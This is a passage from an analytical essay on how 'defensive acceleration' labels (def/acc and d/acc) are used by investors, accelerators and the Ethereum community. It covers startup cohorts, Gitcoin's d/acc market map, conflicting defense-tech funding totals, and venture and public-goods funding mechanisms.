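None of these descriptions is mainly military. They differ most clearly by label, with decentralization appearing in every d/acc description and in no def/acc description. But some of the seven def/acc texts copy others, so they are not seven separate judgments about what the label means.

### What defense investors call their work

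Few defense investors seem to use either label, and in public they use other terms. This is hard to confirm because funds also describe their plans in private pitches and unrecorded talks.

The NATO Innovation Fund's *Twenty-four NATO Allies. One mission* describes its field as "defence, security and resilience". It claims to "accelerate innovation" in general, without singling out technologies that favor defenders. Keen Venture Partners, a European investor, writes of protecting the continent's sovereignty and wants software for swarms of unmanned vehicles. In the United States, *The Buyer Changed* (Wandzilak, 2026), an article for the investment firm Alumni Ventures, uses the term "defense tech" and invites readers to join a "Strategic Tech Syndicate". Keen's and Alumni Ventures' descriptions are military, while the NATO fund's is both military and civilian because it looks for dual-use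 companies.

Some investors have much the same interests as Clifford but don't use his label. The NATO Innovation Fund has backed 201 Ventures, a fund whose founder once worked for the CIA and whose interests range "from hypersonics to biosecurity". Its stated mission is to advance "freedom and autonomy in Europe". Autonomy here seems to mean mainly Europe's own, whereas the Holonym Foundation applies the word to individuals who want to resist central control, including control by their own government.

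Paul Kwan, who led the "global resilience" team at the American firm General Catalyst, came even closer to Clifford's list of threats. In an interview for Axios' *Paul Kwan* (2025), he complained that venture investors were neglecting biological threats. But when asked about the future of defense, Kwan began with the need to rebuild American defense and industry against a rival superpower. Clifford began with dangerous technologies, whoever might use them. The two could easily invest in the same vaccine company, but Kwan's reasoning also supports buying better offensive weapons, which Clifford's does not obviously do.

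Defense hackathons also have their own vocabulary. One took place in November 2024 on the USS Hornet, a ship in California, and was originally titled "In Defense of the West", according to Deep Tech Week's *USS Hornet Defense Tech Hackathon*. A year later, European Defense Tech Hub's *European Defense Tech Hackathon* (2025) announced that it was time to "accelerate European defense innovation". That event, held in Berlin and cohosted by the German armed forces' innovation unit, ended five days before BlueDot's London hackathon began. The registration site shows 601 attendees in Berlin and 156 at BlueDot's event in San Francisco. The defense series was for armies and BlueDot's was for AI safety, though they had similar formats and nearly the same words in their titles.

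Entrepreneurs First was involved in both defensive acceleration and military technology. In June 2024, within six weeks of Clifford's post, it helped run a defense hackathon in Munich with the venture fund Inflection. The sponsors included Helsing, which makes military software and drones, and the organizers worked with Ukraine's defense ministry to choose the challenges. The announcement in Inflection's newsletter, svrgn's *European Defense Tech Hackathon* (2024), has a heading about a Europe "in need of acceleration", but never uses the terms "def/acc" or "d/acc".

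The Munich event is good evidence that one accelerator, Entrepreneurs First, worked on both defensive acceleration and defense technology. It is also some evidence against the claim that people used "defensive acceleration" as a name for defense technology, because the announcement didn't use the term even though the event was openly military and Entrepreneurs First was a partner. However, Inflection wrote the announcement, and Entrepreneurs First might have worded it differently.

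Inflection also justified the event in language similar to Buterin's. svrgn praised Ukraine's military innovation as "highly decentralized" because companies, volunteers and army units were all contributing equipment, and said that armed forces needed the best technology to protect democratic societies. In this usage, many people make the weapons and an elected government decides how to use them. Buterin's condition is about who holds power once the technology exists, so having many suppliers would not be enough to meet it.

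Even investors close to the def/acc hackathons often prefer another name. Esben Kran, who founded Apart and judged BlueDot's event in San Francisco, also cofounded Seldon Labs, which calls itself an accelerator for "AI security and assurance". Assurance means checking that a system works as its makers say, so the term describes a service that customers can buy, which "defensive acceleration" does not. The invitation to Seldon's event *Inside Seldon Lab* offered founders advice on how to "position defensive tech for venture-scale outcomes". Juniper Ventures, which had worked with Apart on its startup hackathon, uses similar language, and the assurance company DNV described it as an investor in "AI assurance" when DNV put $2.5 million into its second fund.

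## What is built under each label

The companies that came out of Clifford's 2024 program should be better evidence of what def/acc meant in practice than his invitation. But Entrepreneurs First seems never to have published a list of them, so anyone studying the cohort has to infer its members from dates and products. Gitcoin published a directory of 72 d/acc projects in February 2026, but it gives only a name and a link for each.

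### The companies from Clifford's cohort

Clifford planned a small cohort whose last members would join on 2 September 2024. Its two 12-week stages would have ended in mid-February 2025, so its companies most likely pitched to investors at the demo day Entrepreneurs First held in April. Entrepreneurs First listed 24 companies for that event without saying which program each had come through. The list is alphabetical and stops at R, so it may be incomplete.

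Other accounts of the cohort don't supply the missing details. Microsoft named none of the startups it was supporting, and *Hacking away at p doom*, written by two former interns, says only that the cohort "created companies building defensive technologies".

Most of the 24 companies have nothing to do with the threats Clifford described. One answers messages from guests at rental properties, another makes video ads, and a third inspects returned shoes. Five could plausibly belong to the cohort because their products fit his themes or they started at about the right time. None of the five mentions open code or open designs in its pitch. The last column of the table gives a judgment about possible misuse rather than recorded harm.

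| Company | Threat addressed | Main customers | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutable Tactics | Hostile drones and jamming | Armed forces | Could coordinate drones in an attack |
| HelmGuard AI | Cyberattacks and misbehaving AI agents | Finance, insurance, healthcare and industry | Collects sensitive information about its customers' weaknesses |
| Parakeet Security | Attacks on AI systems that speak | AI laboratories and large companies | Its knowledge of weaknesses could help attackers |
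| Callosum | Dependence on a few suppliers of computing power | Companies that run AI on several kinds of chip | Makes powerful AI easier to run for any purpose |
| ChronosDx | Disease | Laboratories and makers of diagnostic tests | Little, apart from leaks of health data |

A product that fits Clifford's themes is weak evidence that its maker belonged to his cohort. For example, Entrepreneurs First presented Nplicon at its summer 2024 demo day, before the cohort began, though the company's product fits his question about pandemics well. Nplicon makes faster PCR machines, which laboratories use to detect viruses, and it was working with an American infectious disease laboratory.

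Mutable Tactics is the only one of the 24 that pitched itself mainly to armed forces. According to Defence Online (2026), Colin MacLeod, a former British Army officer, and Enrique Muñoz de Cote, a specialist in AI for robots, founded the company in August 2024. This is consistent with Clifford's willingness to take a few teams that were already building. The main achievement the company presented at the demo day was beating 75 teams, including large defense contractors, in a Danish-Ukrainian counter-drone competition. Counter-drone work puts the company close to the kind of physical defense Buterin accepts.

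By March 2026 the description had become broader. Mutable Tactics had raised $2.1 million from investors including Entrepreneurs First and the British government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund (Tech.eu, *British defence tech outfit Mutable Tactics raises over $2M in pre-seed round*, 2026). Its software lets a human operator give a group of drones a general instruction, which the drones then work out how to carry out together, even if the enemy has jammed their radio links. Martin (2026) wrote in the lead investor's announcement, *Mutable Tactics closes pre-seed funding round*, that the software would work for drones in the air, at sea and on the ground. Maureen Haverty of the same firm told UKTN (2026) that it lets cheap drones work as a team without the buyer having to upgrade each one.

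A team of drones that keeps working under jamming could intercept incoming drones, but it could also attack a power station. The two descriptions suggest that "counter-drone" can describe a use of the software rather than the software itself. They do not prove that the company changed its product, since the competition may just have been its best news in April 2025.

If Mutable Tactics was in the cohort, def/acc produced at least one military company, which would fit what Clifford had written about missile defense. The company would also be the closest anyone has come to applying the label to weapons, depending on whether software that coordinates drones counts as a weapon. But there is no sign that the company or its investors ever called it def/acc.

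HelmGuard shows that judging a company by its founders can be misleading. Its chief executive, John Daley, spent eight years as an executive at Palantir and led that firm's largest cybersecurity deal, worth $200 million over five years, according to Entrepreneurs First. But HelmGuard started with pilots at financial firms. When it raised $7.3 million in September 2026, it had customers in finance, insurance, healthcare and industry, according to Coverager's *HelmGuard raises $7.3 million*. Its AI agents review the risks from customers' suppliers and monitor other AI agents.

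Parakeet Security, founded by audio AI researchers, protects systems that talk to people, and CybersecTools lists AI laboratories among Parakeet's customers. Protecting such systems is close to Clifford's question about how to live with very large numbers of AI agents. ChronosDx is a looser fit. Its sensor chip can detect tiny traces of disease in under 20 minutes, which would be useful in an epidemic, but the company pitches it for diagnosis in general.

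Callosum is the hardest of the five to call defensive, and it may do more for decentralization than for defense. It went through Entrepreneurs First in 2024, according to the event page for *Building Breakout Companies*, but the page doesn't confirm that it was in Clifford's cohort. Its software divides AI tasks among chips from different manufacturers. Fortune (2026) reported that the British government was funding its research because it wants cloud computing that depends less on American companies. Buterin would probably like the wider choice of suppliers, but the software also gets more AI work out of existing chips, and he wanted the world to be able to cut its computing power sharply in an emergency.

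The demo days before April give a rough baseline. The summer 2024 event had 18 companies. One of them, Iris Lab, was developing lasers to power drones from a distance and had agreements with drone manufacturers, but its pitch mentioned no military customers. Entrepreneurs First presented another 11 companies in January 2025, with products ranging from royalty-free music to software for fruit growers, and none of them pitched to armed forces either. Of the 53 companies at the three events, only Mutable Tactics put defense first. That is too few to show a trend, but Entrepreneurs First does not appear to have turned def/acc into a channel for military startups.

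In the Alignment Forum's guide *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, Chris Leong, an outsider, had expected def/acc to produce "a wide variety of startups". Leong thought some might reduce the risk of human extinction, while others might make autonomous weapons or medical diagnostic software, which would probably leave that risk unchanged. Mutable Tactics and ChronosDx come fairly close to the guesses about weapons and diagnostics. Leong worried less that def/acc would become military than that "defensive" was broad enough to include companies irrelevant to AI safety.

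### A founder who used the idea

Asymmetric Security is a clearer case of a founder who had the idea in mind, although it apparently came from a later cohort. The company uses AI to investigate cyberattacks. Its cofounder Zainab Ali Majid had spent years reading log files by hand to work out what hackers had done. She told Jacob Haimes in a podcast interview that "defensive accelerationist theory" was behind her thinking, or at least in tune with it, when she became interested in using AI to strengthen defenses.

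The company started by investigating a common kind of fraud called business email compromise. An attacker gets into someone's email account and uses it to send new bank details to a person who can make payments. An investigator has to find out how the attacker got in, what they saw and whether they still have access. Entrepreneurs First advertises the service at half the price other firms charge.

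This service for people who have been hacked is defensive in the ordinary sense, and its first customers are companies rather than armies. It is not especially decentralized, since customers hire a firm and give it access to their records. Her cofounder Alexis Carlier, who once led AI security programs at RAND, told SecurityWeek that he wanted to make AI "an overwhelming advantage for defenders". He also called the theft of AI models one of the most serious security risks "facing the West", a phrase that would suit a defense investor.

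### Gitcoin's map of d/acc

Gitcoin's *d/acc Market Map* (2026) is much broader. It divides projects into "Atoms" (the physical world) and "Bits" (the digital world), and also into "Survive" (preventing disasters) and "Thrive" (helping people cooperate and make decisions over the long term).

The directory has 72 entries. Grouped by what they do, they come out as follows.

| What the projects do | Entries | Examples |
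|---|---|---|
| Health and disease detection | 4 | Varro, OpenWater |
| Devices, robots and phone software | 5 | K-Scale Labs, GrapheneOS |
| Food, land records and civic services | 4 | Edible Garden City, Rwanda Cadastre |
| Energy | 2 | Energy Web Foundation, Power Ledger |
| Private messaging and networks | 6 | Session, SimpleXChat |
| Digital identity | 5 | Privado ID, Worldcoin |
| Security audits and rewards for finding flaws | 5 | Trail of Bits, Immunefi |
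| Cryptography and secure storage of assets | 6 | Aztec Network, Zama |
| Group decision-making and digital wallets | 6 | Aragon, Safe |
| Fact-checking, verification and forecasting | 4 | CheckMate, Metaculus |
| Digital money, grants and payments | 7 | Circle, Octant |
| Data, file storage and code hosting | 7 | Filecoin, Radicle |
| Trading and transfers between blockchains | 5 | UniswapX, Wormhole |
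| Data feeds for blockchains | 4 | Chainlink, Pyth |
| Research institutes | 2 | Foresight Institute, Plurality Institute |

None of the 72 entries in the directory is a recognizable maker of weapons or border equipment. This is fairly strong evidence that Gitcoin does not think of d/acc as military technology. It is weaker evidence about who buys the products, because a security auditor such as Trail of Bits could work for a defense ministry without the directory showing it.

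Governments appear on the list in a civilian role, with Dubai's property platform, Rwanda's land registry and a digital identity project in Buenos Aires. Reliable land records can protect people from having their homes taken, but a state registry also lets the state decide who owns what. Gitcoin evidently accepted some projects that depend on a central authority.

Only the first 15 entries belong mainly to the physical world, and two of those are phone operating systems. The groups for digital money and payments, storage, blockchain transfers and data feeds contain 23 entries. Gitcoin acknowledged that the physical side was underdeveloped. It cited as an exception the more than $400 million that Buterin's funds, Balvi and Kanro, had given to biological defense.

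Gitcoin argued that the many financial tools it included, such as payment systems, are defensive because they help fund defenses. In its account, cryptographic proof of identity stops one person from pretending to be many, so a community can let its members vote on grants. Those grants can pay for open medical tools, which protect the people who keep everything else running.

But almost any useful business could qualify in the same way. A bank can lend money to a vaccine maker, but that doesn't make banking a defensive technology. Some of the directory's entries have a much more direct claim. Varro makes sensors that detect germs in the air, and Session lets people send private messages. The claim of a service that exchanges digital tokens depends on a long chain of good uses by other people.

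The map looks a lot like the relabeling that Buterin predicted. People from the Ethereum community made it and gave that community's tools most of the space, including an entry for Gitcoin itself. If the meaning of d/acc has shifted here, it has shifted toward ordinary blockchain business rather than military work.

The directory is also informal. Gitcoin called it a community contribution, left out projects whose websites it could not confirm, and invited readers to propose corrections. The directory omits some examples mentioned in its own explanatory text, such as the messaging service Signal and the open chip design RISC-V. The percentages would change if different volunteers had compiled it, but a few additions probably wouldn't make it a list of arms companies.

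Gitcoin cited Clifford's cohort as a sign that institutions had begun to see defensive technology as a good basis for companies. Some d/acc supporters thus welcomed def/acc in general. But the map includes none of the 24 companies from the April demo day, so Gitcoin did not endorse Mutable Tactics or any other likely member of the cohort.

### The Devcon program

The day of d/acc talks at Devcon in November 2024 also shows what Buterin's followers consider part of the idea. The archive entry for Buterin's ten-minute opening talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), lists computer security for crypto, public knowledge, and brain technology and longevity, in addition to biology, decentralized AI and physical resilience. The economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado joined him for the half-hour *d/acc closing panel* (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024).

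As on Gitcoin's map, weapons and borders are missing, but finance is much less prominent. Longevity fits least well, because treatments that slow aging would save lives but protect people from a natural process rather than an attacker. By including it, the organizers also used "defensive" broadly.

The program and the map are not fully independent, because both drew on Buterin's ideas and the Ethereum community. They are consistent on military products partly because the same circle of people produced both. They provide no evidence about def/acc founders in London, who had different investors and may never have read either one.

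### Military work at Entrepreneurs First

Besides the Munich hackathon, Entrepreneurs First helped run another military hackathon in El Segundo, a center for hardware startups near Los Angeles. Its co-hosts were the venture firm 8VC and a group called Apollo Defense. Their invitation, *El Segundo Defense Tech Hackathon*, promised to connect young engineers with investors and American military leaders. The US Department of Defense and its National Security Innovation Network supplied problems in counter-drone work, AI and electronic warfare (disrupting an enemy's radio signals or protecting one's own). Participants could also choose other defense problems, and the organizers wanted solutions that people could use "on the battlefield".

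The invitation is undated and doesn't use the term "def/acc". If the hackathon took place before May 2024, Entrepreneurs First was already doing military work when Clifford introduced the label, so the label could not have led to the hackathon. If it took place afterward, it was another openly military event without the label, like the one in Munich.

The London hackathon for AI safety startups that Clifford opened was connected to def/acc. The page for BlueDot and Entrepreneurs First's *AI Security Hackathon* described him as someone who "ran def/acc" and suggested civilian projects such as detecting fake voices and testing AI models for weaknesses. But the event is weak evidence of the accelerator's strategy, because two interns organized it in a fortnight without first asking their employer's permission, and BlueDot paid for most of it.

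Entrepreneurs First has continued to back companies with military or drone-industry customers. One of them, Helicon, makes carbon fiber for drone frames, which can be used in delivery drones or armed ones. Entrepreneurs First advertised that Helicon had $18.5 million in letters of intent, in which customers say they expect to buy but usually don't commit to it.

Hadean, which makes simulation software, is a more important case because Entrepreneurs First promotes it as a future leader of the British defense industry. The accelerator was Hadean's first institutional investor. It invested again in March 2026 and announced in *New funding for Hadean* (Entrepreneurs First, 2026) that the company could become "the UK's first defence unicorn" (a private company worth at least $1 billion).

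The announcement does not mention def/acc. It is good evidence of shared investors, the weakest of the three claims about reinterpretation, but little evidence that people have changed what the label means. Entrepreneurs First also backed Aztec, which builds privacy technology, appears on Gitcoin's d/acc map, and is among the successes Clifford names. Counting Hadean's battlefield software as def/acc because Entrepreneurs First invested in it would mean counting Aztec's privacy network too. The accelerator funds many kinds of company, and Clifford's label covered only one of its programs.

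### Classifying Hadean

Hadean is also a good test case for classifying products that might have both civilian and military buyers. The classification depends on what people call the product, who buys it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, what it could do in the wrong hands, and who controls it.

Hadean's chief executive, Craig Beddis, calls the company's product a "sovereign defence technology platform", and Entrepreneurs First calls it "dual-use", so it does not carry either of the acceleration labels.

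Hadean is harder to classify by customer. The announcement names Britain's Ministry of Defence and describes growth in the United States and allied markets. It also promises wider use as a dual-use platform, but it names no civilian customer. Hadean's investor calls it dual-use, which fits the markets it hopes to enter, but its known buyers would make it a defense company. Known buyers seem the better guide, because nearly any simulation software could be adapted for a city planner or a hospital, so Hadean counts as defense technology for now.

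Whether Hadean's product favors defenders depends on which part one considers. The company offers wargaming, battlefield training, and command and control, which helps commanders follow events and direct their forces. An army can use a simulated war to practice stopping an invasion or to plan one, and training makes soldiers better at both. Command software might help a small force react quickly to a surprise attack, but it would also help the attacker coordinate.

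By Buterin's stricter test, which does not assume that good people are in charge, nothing in Hadean's software itself favors the defender. Someone could reasonably argue that Britain and its allies are more likely to use the software to deter an invasion than to start one, but that is a judgment about the customer, similar to Buterin's remark about the Black Sea Fleet.

A simulation cannot hurt anyone directly. Losing control of one is less dangerous than losing control of an armed drone, but more dangerous than losing control of an air filter. Hadean plans to move its tools into live operations, and the risk grows as the product gets closer to decisions about real forces. A person might reasonably rate the danger as low for the training software but higher for command and control.

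Control is where Hadean fits d/acc least. A government runs the software, some of it in classified settings, so citizens cannot inspect what it does. The word "sovereign" suggests that Britain will be able to rely on its own technology, which could spread power among countries. Yet Hadean is also integrating its tools into Foundry, a data platform made by Palantir, the American company Buterin feared governments would come to depend on. "Sovereign" therefore leaves it unclear whether the customer is getting independence from foreign governments or from foreign companies. The announcement does not discuss personal data, so there is no basis for judging Hadean's effect on privacy.

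The result is a military product with possible civilian uses, no clear advantage for defenders and a high degree of central control. Careful people could disagree about whether it is dual-use and how dangerous it is, but they would find it harder to call it d/acc. It might qualify under Clifford's looser definition if he accepted that better-prepared armies protect people from nuclear war or another large threat, though he has not made that argument for Hadean.

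A new customer could change part of this classification even if the code stayed the same. If a local government bought Hadean's software to rehearse an evacuation, the company would be dual-use in practice, and the new use would be plainly protective. Mutable Tactics has described itself as "starting with defense", which suggests that it may look for civilian customers later. Asymmetric Security plans to move the other way, from email fraud to attacks by foreign states, which could bring it government clients. A list made in 2025 or 2026 therefore reflects what companies were selling then, and they could fall into different categories a few years later.

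## Where the money comes from and what it rewards

Mutable Tactics promoted its success in a counter-drone competition in 2025. A year later it was selling software for drones of every kind, and its investors included a government fund. Money is an obvious explanation for such a change. If armies pay better than hospitals or villages, founders who set out to protect people may end up working for armies, whatever they call themselves. The investment totals are large enough to make this plausible, but the firms that publish them define defense technology differently.

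### Record totals that disagree

The highest figures come from PitchBook, a company that sells data on private investment. Garfinkle reported that it counted 269 deals worth $37.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The total value was 117.5 percent higher than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $17.4 billion. In the PitchBook report *Vertical Snapshot*, Javaheri (2025) gave the same $37.9 billion total for all of 2024, but across 804 deals. The average deal therefore tripled, from about $47 million in 2024 to about $141 million in the third quarter of 2026.

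PitchBook's figure for the first quarter of 2026 was $19.8 billion in July, according to Garfinkle (2026), *The defense tech boom has become a bubble*, and $24.4 billion in a later report cited in November by Hussain (2026), *How To Start a Defence Tech Startup in the UK*. PitchBook publishes preliminary totals, labeled "First Look" in *Defense Tech*, its index of research on the sector, and evidently keeps revising them. In August 2025 it counted $9.3 billion for the first quarter of that year, but by July 2026 Fortune reported about $17 billion for the same quarter. Deals reported late could explain part of that increase, and reclassified companies probably explain some of the rest. With either figure for the first quarter of 2026, the total for the first nine months of the year is between $75 billion and $80 billion.

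Dealroom, another data company, counts far less. It found that startups in NATO countries raised $6.5 billion in 2024, about a sixth of PitchBook's worldwide total, according to Resilience Media's *European defence tech funding surges* (2025). For Europe alone, Dealroom counted $7.4 billion in 2026 up to 20 September, compared with $2.6 billion in all of 2025. It forecast $10.5 billion for the full year, according to Ruitenberg's *European defense startups to raise record $10.5 billion in 2026, Dealroom forecasts* (2026). Seven very large rounds supplied over 85 percent of the money raised in Europe, and 47 percent of the money raised there was American, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Europe’s $10.5B defence tech boom and the exit gap underneath it* (2026).

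Dealroom and NATO Innovation Fund's *Defence, Security and Resilience in Europe* (2026) gives a second Dealroom total for Europe in 2025, $8.7 billion, which is more than three times the first. Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) gives $14.6 billion for the first five months of 2026, less than PitchBook found in the first three. Tech Times names Anduril, Shield AI and the shipbuilder Saronic among the companies that raised the most.

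| Count | Area and period | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, in Javaheri | World, 2024 | $37.9 billion | Eleven segments, from missiles to biotechnology |
| PitchBook, in Hussain | World, first quarter of 2026 | $24.4 billion | PitchBook's defense technology category |
| PitchBook, in Garfinkle | Third quarter of 2026 | $37.9 billion | The same category |
| Dealroom, in Resilience Media | NATO countries, 2024 | $6.5 billion | Defense startups |
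| Dealroom, in Nexithon Technologies | Europe, to 20 September 2026 | $7.4 billion | Defense startups, with space and robotics as separate sectors |
| Dealroom and NATO Innovation Fund | Europe, 2025 | $8.7 billion | Advanced technology for defense, security and resilience |
| Tech Times | First five months of 2026 | $14.6 billion | Startups described as makers of autonomous weapons |

### What the larger counts include

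PitchBook's eleven segments, which include renewable energy, biotechnology, computer chips and quantum science, received $54.8 billion in the year to June 2025. The largest, advanced computing and software, received $16.5 billion. The segment that PitchBook calls "defense-specific", which includes missiles, munitions and laser weapons, received $564 million, or about 1 percent. That understates the money for weapons, because drone makers belong to a different segment, autonomous systems, which received $10.5 billion. But the $54.8 billion total is too high a figure for arms spending, because it also covers batteries and laboratory tools.

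PitchBook counts exits (sales or stock market listings that let investors cash out) just as broadly. *Defense Tech VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026) named Nvidia's roughly $20 billion deal with the AI chip company Groq as the main defense technology exit of late 2025.

Dealroom and the NATO Innovation Fund also define the field broadly. Their six areas include energy security, supply chains and "crisis preparedness", which covers biotechnology, water and food. Of the nine largest funding rounds they list for 2025, three went to quantum computing. Another, worth $600 million, went to Isomorphic Labs, a London company that uses AI to discover drugs. The list also includes Helsing's €600 million round.

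Broad labels can hide a shortage of military investment too. *Europe's Defense Tech Boom* (Atanasova, 2026) describes a report on "Tough Tech" in ten countries on NATO's eastern flank, from Finland to Bulgaria. Space and quantum companies received 84 percent of the money in 2026. Drones, ground robots, advanced materials, and command and surveillance systems together received 2 percent.

These categories overlap heavily with the physical half of Buterin's program, since investors now count local energy and disease detection alongside missiles. But within the European total, investment in energy security fell in 2025 at every stage of company growth, while investment in the military areas grew strongly at the early and late stages. For counter-drone systems, the military product closest to Buterin's examples, PitchBook recorded $21.2 million of investment in 2023 and $324.9 million in the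 first half of 2025, still only about 1 percent of its total for those six months.

### Which came first

Investors were moving into defense before the term d/acc existed, so the label cannot have started the boom. In *Vertical Snapshot*, published on 22 May 2023, six months before Buterin's essay, Javaheri (2023) counted $135.3 billion of investment between 2016 and 2022. Javaheri also noted that the top segments were "not necessarily about defense", with renewable energy in first place.

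Three days later, Sraders (2023), in *VCs are betting on defense tech in 2023*, asked investors for their reasons. They named the war in Ukraine, faster government contracts, slowing growth at ordinary software companies, and the success of Palantir and SpaceX. Andreessen's firm had already set aside $500 million for companies that support American interests, including in defense. Bob Ackerman of AllegisCyber distinguished offense from defense independently of Buterin, saying his firm would not back offensive technology such as tools for cyberattack.

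PitchBook's yearly totals for defense investment fell from $50.9 billion in 2021 to $34.1 billion in 2022 and $28.1 billion in 2023, before recovering to $37.9 billion in 2024. Buterin published his essay in 2023, near the bottom of this slump. A chart starting that year would show d/acc and defense investment rising together, but one starting in 2019 would also show an earlier boom that peaked two years before the essay. The pattern differed in Europe, where defense and security investment grew 30 percent, to $5.2 billion in 2024, while venture funding as a whole shrank by 45 percent in two years, according to the head of Dealroom, quoted by the NATO Innovation Fund (2025).

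It is harder to tell whether the boom in defense investment then changed what people meant by defensive acceleration. If it had, their descriptions should have become more military as the money grew, but they seem to have become less so. Between 2024 and 2026, Clifford's descriptions of def/acc moved away from missile defense and toward AI, while that investment climbed to record levels.

If money influenced the wording, it may have been AI money. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reports that AI companies took $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion in American venture investment in the first half of 2026. A founder looking for the largest source of capital would have had more reason to say "AI security" than "missile defense". But this is a guess about motives, and aggregate figures cannot confirm it because they show only what investors funded.

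### Why a fund might prefer an army as the customer

Even if the term "defensive acceleration" kept its meaning, money could still change what founders build because of how venture funds earn their returns. Entrepreneurs First pays its first $125,000 for 8 percent of a company. Ignoring the shares that later investors receive, that stake is worth $800,000 if the company sells for $10 million and $80 million if it sells for $1 billion. One billion-dollar sale brings in as much as a hundred $10 million sales, so a fund has good reason to turn down a useful business that will stay small.

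Investors call this pattern the power law, and the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) cites a few enormous recent exits as its best illustration. Trae Stephens, a cofounder of Anduril and a partner at Founders Fund, told Garfinkle that people who invested in space companies but not in SpaceX probably lost money. He expected defense to have few winners as well.

Such a company needs a big enough customer. White & Case's *Boots off the ground* notes that Congress approved an American defense budget of more than $1 trillion for 2026. A startup that wins a "program of record", its own line in the Pentagon's budget, may have a buyer for many years. Morgan Hitzig of Overmatch Ventures told Fortune that such companies need a lot of money at the start, especially if they make hardware, but can sell very efficiently once the product is proven.

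Founders call the difficult wait between a working product and a large order the "valley of death". Shield AI, which makes military drones, was valued at $12.7 billion in mid-2026 but still had no program of record. Public grants rarely cover the wait. Hussain reports that NATO's DIANA accelerator chose 150 companies from 3,680 applicants for 2026 and gave each €100,000 for its first phase. For now, it is mostly venture investors who pay the engineers until a large order arrives.

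Governments also help attract those investors, so a founder who can sell to an army gains access to investors as well as orders. PitchBook's *谁在资助国防技术*, an analyst note on who funds the sector, credits the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit with more than $4.9 billion in production contracts. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, has backed nearly 480 companies. In November 2026 the British defense ministry and the investment firm Bridgepoint announced a plan to raise £500 million of private capital for defense, security and dual-use companies, according to Tech.eu's *UK Ministry of Defence and Bridgepoint unlock £500M in private capital* (2026).

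### Doubts among the investors

Many people in the business think defense startups are overvalued relative to their sales. In 2026, early-stage companies were raising money at valuations of 17 to 50 times their revenue. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said there was "a bit of a bubble". Most respondents to a survey by the venture firm Venrock called valuations frothy, and the firm agreed. FitzGerald (2026), in *A Tale of Two Markets*, found growing unease in the sector despite record funding.

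Some of these critics have a financial stake in the issue. Stephens complained that too many funds were bidding up the price of deals, but his own fund also bids on them. The two investors who warned of "tourist" money in November would face less competition if that money left. Javaheri, who doesn't invest in the companies, was more cautious. He thought drones and battlefield AI looked crowded, but that it was too early to call the whole sector a bubble.

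If the warnings are right, some founders are building for armies because capital is cheap this year, and they may leave when it isn't. Aidan Madigan-Curtis of the venture firm Eclipse said that new investors get excited about a founder's background, a theme, or who invested last time. For them the theme is "defense tech". Few of them use the term def/acc, which suggests that a missile company gains nothing from calling itself that.

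### Protection that is hard to sell

The same mechanism leads investors to pass over products that are hard to charge for. Buterin argued in 2025 that minimizing central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". A company usually charges for something it controls, such as a patent, a secret design or access to its servers. Rivals can make the same air sensor once its design is published, and nobody can charge a monthly fee for a messaging network that users run themselves.

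Buterin thought business was still possible, and mentioned that several projects funded by Balvi were building companies on open source work. But he observed that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, were proprietary. He thought this made the public trust them less and encouraged each team to worry about beating its rivals, when it was more important to have protection ready before superintelligent AI arrived.

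This part of the argument explains a loss of decentralization better than a move toward weapons. A closed vaccine or security product can earn a venture return without a military customer. Investors have trouble funding open versions, so a founder can drop the decentralized half of Buterin's program for commercial reasons without doing any military work.

### Public goods funding

Buterin's remedy is public goods funding, meaning grants or similar payments for work that benefits many people but is hard to sell. He takes seriously the objections that governments have used public goods to justify heavy-handed planning and that grant committees tend to reward whatever sounds good and whoever knows the right people. His answer is to design better ways of choosing what to fund.

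One of them, quadratic funding, uses a pool of matching money to favor projects with many supporters. The formula adds up the square roots of all the contributions and squares the result:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the formula says the project should receive $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. If one person gives $100, the pool adds nothing. Because the pool is limited, organizers scale the payments down in practice. Buterin acknowledged that the method can become a popularity contest, in which projects that users see do well and the software those projects depend on gets nothing. Optimism, another blockchain network, instead has a small group of experts reward work after it is done, but personal ties matter more under that system.

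His newest proposal, deep funding, gives jurors easier questions because people are bad at judging what a project is worth to humanity. In a well-known study, participants offered about $80 whether the money would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. In deep funding, a juror compares just two projects and says which contributed more to a third, and by how much. Anyone can submit an AI model that fills in the remaining comparisons, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight in the final result.

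The largest sums so far have come from Buterin's own funds, Balvi and Kanro, which by Gitcoin's count have given more than $400 million to biological defense. Based on PitchBook's total for the third quarter of 2026, defense startups raised an average of about $412 million a day, about as much as the two funds had reportedly given altogether. But the grants exceed what PitchBook recorded for counter-drone companies in the first half of 2025, and equal about 70 percent of a year's investment in its "defense-specific" segment.

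A fund that buys shares expects a profit, whereas Balvi gives grants and can pay for an open vaccine design that never earns anything. But money from Buterin's funds still depends heavily on one person, so it falls short of the decentralized funding he wants.

### Civilian buyers

Many customers other than armies need protection, which is a good argument against the claim that money pushes protective companies toward armies. HelmGuard and Asymmetric Security sell to businesses. Several companies in Dealroom and the NATO Innovation Fund's own survey make products that civilians could buy unchanged. InBiome's test identifies bacteria quickly, which is useful to hospitals. Laki Power makes devices that monitor electricity lines, and Ore Energy makes iron-air batteries that can store renewable power for days.

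The civilian market also fluctuates. Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, reported that the number of first-stage cybersecurity deals fell in the third quarter of 2026, the second consecutive quarterly decline, even though American venture investment was strong overall. Startups that protect AI systems did better than most.

Governments may also buy more civilian products. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to spend 5 percent of national output on defense and security by 2035, with 3.5 percent for core military spending and 1.5 percent for wider security, including infrastructure and cyber defense. Hussain advised founders in energy, communications and resilience that they would fit the wider security budget far more easily than a weapons budget. For example, a company could sell batteries to keep a hospital running through a blackout,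 and its government could count the purchase toward the NATO target.

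## Whether military products make defense easier than attack

A government can count both a hospital's batteries and a long-range missile toward the NATO spending target, though only the batteries are clearly protective. Buterin's condition is stricter. It requires a technology to make defense easier relative to attack, which some military products may well do. Scholars of international relations have worked for decades on how to judge whether a technology does this, and the war in Ukraine now provides prices and hit rates for testing it.

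### How to judge the balance

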